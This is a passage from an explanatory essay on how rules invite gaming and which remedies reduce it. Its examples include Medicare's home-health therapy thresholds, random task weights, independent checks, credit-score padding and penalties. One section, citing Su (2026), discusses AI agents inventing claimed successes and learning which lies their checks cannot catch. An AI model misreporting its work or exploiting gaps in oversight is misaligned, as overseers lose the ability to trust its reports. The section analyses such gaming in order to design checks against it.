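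Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta's *Test Design Under Falsification* (2022) studies a related problem, in which applicants take a test and can secretly falsify what it measures, at a cost. As with the raised bar, the best test sets a stricter standard than the principal needs, and acceptable applicants falsify to meet it. But the principal also approves some unacceptable applicants who haven't falsified anything, so that unacceptable applicants have less to gain by cheating.

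The same idea can help with the prize of 0.25. The principal could approve every agent who reports 1 and 36% of everyone else. Claiming certainty would again raise the chance of approval by 64 percentage points, so agents below 0.6 would still tell the truth. With 80 good projects that are worth 1 each and 20 bad ones that lose 1 each, approving 64% of the good projects and none of the bad ones brings in 51.2, while approving all the good ones and 36% of the bad ones brings in 72.8. With 20 good projects and 80 bad ones, the first rule brings in 12.8 and the second loses 8.8, so with a prize this large the principal does need to know how many applicants are good.

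## Which changes to a rule reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

Raising the bar compensates for the exaggeration people are expected to make. Other remedies reduce the incentive to game the rule, but none removes it entirely. In chess, for example, removing the cap on rating gaps stopped the top players from farming weaker opponents but created a new threshold at a rating of 2650.

### Several steps instead of one

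Linear pay removes the jump at a threshold entirely. A less drastic change is to split one large jump into several small ones. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents start evenly spread between 0 and 100, and gaining d points takes effort equivalent to d² in pay. A bonus of 100 for reaching 80 leads everyone who starts within 10 points below 80 to climb to it. If the firm instead pays 25 at each of 65, 70, 75 and 80, an agent climbs to the next step if it is at most 5 points away, and climbing a second step is never worth the extra effort.

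| | One bonus of 100 | Four steps of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who respond | 100 | 200 |
| Average improvement | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Total improvement | 500 points | 500 points |
| Total cost of effort | about 3,330 | about 1,670 |
| Bonuses the firm pays | 30,000 | 32,500 |
| Most that one invented point can earn | 100 | 25 |

The steps produce the same improvement with half the effort and make a small lie much less valuable. But the firm pays slightly more, and there are now four thresholds to aim for instead of one.

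### Ten therapy visits

Medicare has tried a single threshold, a series of steps and no threshold at all in its payments for therapy at home. From October 2000, it paid home health agencies, which send nurses and therapists to housebound patients, a set amount for each 60-day episode of care. The amount depended partly on the patient's condition, but an episode with 10 or more therapy visits earned almost twice as much as one with fewer, according to *Home health services* (2010) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. *Prepare for Change to Therapy Threshold*, in the trade newsletter Home Health & Hospice Week, puts the difference at about $2,500.

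Between 2002 and 2007, the share of episodes with 10 to 13 therapy visits rose from 11% to 15%, while the shares just below and above that range hardly changed. Nothing MedPAC knew about the patients explained the pattern.

In 2008 Medicare replaced the threshold with a series of smaller ones, and agencies responded within a year. The main thresholds in the proposal were at 6, 14 and 20 visits, with gradual payment increases in between, according to Relias Media's *CMS proposes HHA payment changes*.

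| Therapy visits in the episode | Change in payment in 2008 | Share of episodes in 2007 | Share of episodes in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 | up 30% | 9% | 12% |
| 10–13 | down | 15% | about a third lower |
| 14 or more | up 26% | 12% | 15% |

The BMJ article *US Senate criticises home health companies for “gaming” Medicare* (2011) gives official figures for episodes at the thresholds. Episodes with exactly 10 visits fell by 43%, while those with 6, 14 and 20 rose by 19%, 42% and 30%. Patients' needs can hardly have changed so much in a year, or matched the thresholds so closely. In documents the Senate Finance Committee (2011) obtained from four large companies, managers encouraged therapists to aim for the most profitable number of visits.

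The new payment steps were smaller than the old jump. AAPC, a trade publisher, reported that reaching a sixth visit could add nearly $800 in later episodes, and that a sixteenth visit added $263. The smaller steps weakened the incentive to stop at one particular number of visits, but an agency could still earn more by sending a therapist again. Smoothing can't fix this, because under gradually rising payments an agency is still paid for visits the patient doesn't need.

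### Taking visits out of the formula

MedPAC's *Home health services* (2011) recommended basing payment on the patient's condition alone, but this would make payments match costs less closely. The payment formula accounted for 55% of the variation in the cost of episodes when it included therapy visits, and only 7.6% without them. An alternative based on patients' diagnoses and abilities reached 15.3%. The 55% was partly inflated, because therapy visits are themselves a large part of the cost. Still, an agency that is paid the same for cheap and expensive patients has a reason to turn the expensive ones away.

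Medicare made the change in January 2020. To estimate its effect, MedPAC's *The impact of recent changes to the home health prospective payment system* (2026) extended the 2016–2019 trends to 2023 and compared them with what actually happened.

| Visits per stay in 2023 | Expected without the change | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 11.2 | 8.8 | −21.3% |
| Nursing | 7.1 | 6.4 | −9.8% |
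| All visits | 18.8 | 15.9 | −15.3% |

Nursing visits also fell, even though the reform didn't change how Medicare paid for them. Staff shortages after the pandemic may have reduced both kinds of visit. If the shortages cut therapy visits by the same proportion as nursing visits, the payment change would account for only about half of the fall in therapy.

The evidence is mixed on whether patients lost therapy that would have helped them. MedPAC found no substantial difference in how well patients could move or look after themselves at discharge. The rate of preventable hospital stays was 2.1 percentage points lower than expected, though slightly fewer patients went on to live at home without further care. But therapy fell by nearly the same proportion for every condition MedPAC examined, including strokes. If agencies had cut only useless visits, they would presumably have cut more for some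 conditions than for others.

Most of the loss seems to have been in the number of visits rather than in how many patients received any. MedPAC (2021) reported that the share of 30-day periods with any in-person therapy fell from 65% in 2019 to 57% in 2020, but the pandemic kept many therapists out of patients' homes that year. In *Impact of the Patient-Driven Groupings Model on Rehabilitation Services*, Mroz, Dahal and colleagues (2025) studied 2.66 million stays that followed a hospital admission and adjusted for local infection rates. They found that patients were not significantly less likely to receive therapy, but those who did had about one fewer visit of each type. They warn that fewer visits could harm recovery, although they didn't measure it.

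In October 2019, Medicare also stopped rewarding nursing facilities for the volume of therapy they provided, and the evidence on the effects is mixed. Rahman, White and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization*, found that patients with hip fractures received about 13% less therapy, with no change in rehospitalisation or in their abilities at discharge. *The role of declining therapy volumes in skilled nursing facility outcomes* covers 3.5 million stays of all kinds, in which daily therapy fell from 122 minutes to 96.5 straight after the reform. It links the decline to more readmissions and fewer successful returns home. But both outcomes improved slightly at first and worsened only during the pandemic, so the link is hard to interpret. Much of the lost therapy probably did little for patients, but some of it may have been useful.

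Removing visits from the formula also made payment depend more on the patient's recorded condition. Before 2008, CMS had already concluded that agencies' coding explained the rise in recorded severity since 2000. In 2020 the share of patients in the higher-paying groups for disability and additional illnesses rose again, while a severity score that agencies don't control stayed about the same. One small threshold also remains. MedPAC (2025) notes that Medicare pays by the visit for periods with very few visits, so an agency can still gain by adding the visit that qualifies it for the full amount.

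### Hidden and random weights

Smoothing does little when people put all their effort into whichever part of a rule is easiest. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines whether it helps to keep people uncertain about how much each part will count.

An employee has ten hours to divide between two tasks, both of which the firm needs. An hour yields 5 points on one task and 4 on the other, and only she knows which is easier. If the firm pays 1 per point, she spends all ten hours on the easier task and earns 50. The firm instead announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done to choose one task, then pay 2 per point for that task and nothing for the other. As in earlier examples, she values pay at its square root.

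| Hours on the easier and harder task | Pay with published weights | Pay after the coin toss | Certain pay she would value as much as the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 50 | 0 or 100 | 25 |
| 5.6 and 4.4 | 45.6 | 36 or 56 | 45 |
| 5 and 5 | 45 | 40 or 50 | 44.9 |

She now divides her time almost evenly, because she can't bear the risk of earning nothing. The firm gets balanced work without knowing which task she finds easier, but she is worse off than with a guaranteed 50. To compensate her for the risk, the firm would have to raise the rate from 2 to about 2.22 and pay 50.6 on average, 0.6 more than the guaranteed amount.

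The method works only if the agent knows more than the principal and dislikes risk, and the principal wants balanced effort. An agent who cared only about average pay would ignore the coin and stay with the easier task. A floor can have the same effect. If the firm guaranteed this employee at least 16, putting all ten hours into the easier task would earn her 16 or 100, which she values as much as a sure 49. Ederer and colleagues consider only linear pay, so their model has no such floor. They find cases in this model where uncertain weights work better than published ones and eliminate the principal's entire loss from the agent's private knowledge.

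In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted to keep candidates for the civil service from knowing which topics an examination would cover, so that they would study them all. Bevan and Hood proposed more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals for the same reason. U.S. News has published the weights it uses to rank American law schools, and some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, while some created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment rate. U.S. News has said it will reveal less about its method.

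Random weights are easier to defend than secret ones, because the principal can publish the odds and draw the weights in public. Insiders may learn secret weights, and a principal who sees the results first can choose weights that favour a friend. Under either method, two people who do the same amount of work on different tasks may receive different pay. Manheim rates randomisation as harder to corrupt than most remedies, but worse for simplicity and fairness.

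Smoothing a threshold is usually better than hiding its position. If a firm pays a bonus of 100 for passing a line that it will draw at random between 70 and 90, the average incentive is the same as with a commission of 5 a point over that range. But the bonus also depends on where the line happens to fall, which adds risk. A random line makes more sense when the decision has to be yes or no, such as whether to carry out a tax inspection.

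### Checks that miss the same things

Uncertain weights influence how people divide their effort, but they don't stop anyone from inventing results. For that, a principal can compare each claim with several sources. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, works out how much this helps when AI agents report on their own work, and the arithmetic applies equally to people. If each of K independent checks catches a share s of false claims, the share that escapes them all is

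(1 − s)^K

If each check catches 60% of false claims (s = 0.6), one check lets 40% through, two let 16% through, and three let 6.4% through. Su uses the share that gets through as an upper bound on how much an agent can gain from gaming, provided that getting caught leaves the agent no better off. In Su's simulation, a package that included such checks reduced false claims from 33% of all claimed successes to 11.5%. Su built the agents' responses to incentives into the simulation, so it shows what the theory implies, not how real agents behave.

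Adding checks also flags more honest claims. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, three independent checks flag about 14% at least once. Someone then has to review those claims, or honest agents lose money.

Independence is the weak point. Suppose 30% of false claims are of a kind that no check can recognise, while each check catches six out of seven of the rest. Each still catches 60% overall. But three of them together now let through

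0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³

which is about 30.2%, nearly five times the bound. A tenth check would make almost no difference. And that is with lies of every kind in their original proportions. An agent who learns what the checks miss will tell only that kind of lie, and then they catch nothing.

An additional check is more useful if the person doing it has different information or interests from the previous checkers. Three auditors who rely on a hospital's own records will all fail to notice that staff entered a patient's arrival late. In New York, the teachers who marked exams a second time worked at the same school as the first marker and shared that marker's sympathy for the pupil.

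*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) makes the same point about audits of social media. Regulators may want to limit how much harmful content a platform recommends, as measured by an automatic detector. The platform can respond by replacing a hateful post with a reworded version that the detector scores lower. A low average error rate doesn't prevent this, because the platform can concentrate on the cases the detector gets wrong.

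Their fix is to group posts with the same meaning and give every post the highest score in its group. In one of their artificial examples, a feed's average score may not exceed 0.20, but a reworded harmful post scores only 0.10, so a feed of only such posts would pass. After the fix, every harmful post scores at least 0.85, so at most 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, of the feed can be harmful. However, the auditor has to list the groups in advance, and a harmless post in the wrong group also gets the high score. The fix doesn't cover new wordings outside the list.

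### When a better metric increases gaming

Gans and Kominers (2026) show in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that making a metric harder to inflate can increase gaming if the improvement is only partial. The outcome depends on whether scores set a price, such as a wage or an interest rate, or allot a fixed number of places by rank.

When a lender bases interest rates on a credit score, a borrower's gain from padding her score depends on how many points an hour of padding adds and how much the lender improves its offer for each point. If most of the variation in scores comes from padding, a sensible lender gives little weight to a high score. When the score becomes harder to pad, each hour adds fewer points, but the lender also trusts each point more. If padding was the larger source of variation, the added trust outweighs the lost points, and borrowers pad more.

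When rank decides who gets a fixed number of places, trust in the scores no longer matters. A university with 100 places will fill them all however much it believes the scores. As padding becomes less effective, scores get closer together, so each extra point moves an applicant past more rivals. But this never fully makes up for the points that padding no longer adds.

An example with invented numbers shows the same pattern. Applicants' real quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, their hours of padding have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. If an hour of padding adds *a* points, the lender should credit a share 4/(4 + *a*²) of any lead in the score as real quality. The third column multiplies that share by *a*. The last column divides *a* by the standard deviation of the scores, to show how far an hour of padding moves an applicant relative to the others.

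| Points from an hour of padding | Share of a lead that the lender credits | Gain from an hour if scores set prices | Gain from an hour if rank allots places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lender would have to reduce the effect of padding from 6 points to less than 0.67, a cut of almost 90%, to bring the incentive in the third column below its starting value of 0.6. A smaller cut would lead borrowers to waste more time on padding, although the scores would still become more informative. Gans and Kominers also identify conditions under which some gaming helps to sort applicants, so that a perfect metric would sort them less well. These results are all theoretical and assume that lenders adjust their trust correctly. If a lender kept its old terms after improving the score, padding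 would fall.

### Longer windows, later review and penalties

If a firm replaces a salesperson's monthly target of 80 with a yearly one of 960, she has a reason to shift orders only at the end of December. Good and bad luck also cancel out more over a year than over a month, which is one argument for judging hospitals on the whole year rather than on March alone.

The drawback of an annual target is that people who fall behind can stay behind for a long time. A salesperson who has sold 560 by the end of September needs about 133 a month to reach 960, and may well give up until January. A monthly target would give her a fresh start in October. Manheim adds that people may respond less to a reward at the end of the year than to a prompt one.

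Medicare instead shortened its payment period for home care in 2020, from 60 days to 30. Because each new period brings another payment, some observers feared that agencies would keep patients on longer. There was little sign of this in 2023, when patients averaged 2.7 periods, compared with the 2.6 that MedPAC expected from earlier trends. So a shorter window doesn't always lead to gaming, though this comparison can't show whether agencies changed the timing of visits within a stay.

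Later review lets a principal judge a result with information that wasn't available at the time. Before the 2008 reform, federal inspectors reviewed home care claims with 10 to 12 therapy visits and disallowed between 22% and 88% of those they checked. These reviews don't seem to have deterred agencies much, because the share of episodes just above the threshold was still high in 2007. Reading medical records is slow, inspectors see only a small part of them, and a therapist can usually find a reason for a tenth visit. A firm can instead hold back part of a bonus for a year and cancel it if customers return the goods, though employees will place less value on pay that is delayed and uncertain.

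Penalties add to the effect of any check. If a lie gains G, escapes with probability e and brings a penalty P when caught, lying doesn't pay on average as long as

P ≥ eG / (1 − e)

If the bonus is 100, the penalty needed to deter lying is at least 67 with one check that catches 60% of lies, but only about 7 with three such checks that are independent. With the shared blind spot, the required penalty rises to 43, and no penalty deters an agent who knows that nobody can detect her kind of lie.

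Limited liability restricts how much an agent can pay, and a severe penalty seriously harms anyone wrongly accused. Penalties for falsification also don't deter legal gaming, such as keeping hospital patients until the "magic day".

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slope or several steps | Aiming at one line | Extra output that does no good; false reports | Often higher payments, including for results people would have reached anyway |
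| Dropping the gamed measure | Work done only for the payment | Misrecording whatever replaces it | Less accurate payment; possibly less useful work |
| Random or secret weights | Concentrating on the easiest task | False reports; agents who don't mind risk or have a floor | Extra pay for risk; unequal pay for similar work |
| Several independent checks | Most false reports | Whatever all the checks miss | Inspection; more honest people flagged |
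| A metric that is harder to inflate | Gaming for places allotted by rank | More gaming where scores set prices, if the improvement is partial | Designing and maintaining the metric |
| A longer window | Moving results within the window | Moving them across its end | Slower feedback; people who fall behind give up for longer |
| Later review | Rewards for unnecessary or short-lived results | Cases that nobody reviews | Delay and disputes over judgement |
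| Penalties for falsification | Lies that are likely to come to light | Legal gaming and undetectable lies | Harm to people wrongly accused |
| A raised bar | Approving bad projects | Exaggerated reports | Good projects refused if the bar is wrong |
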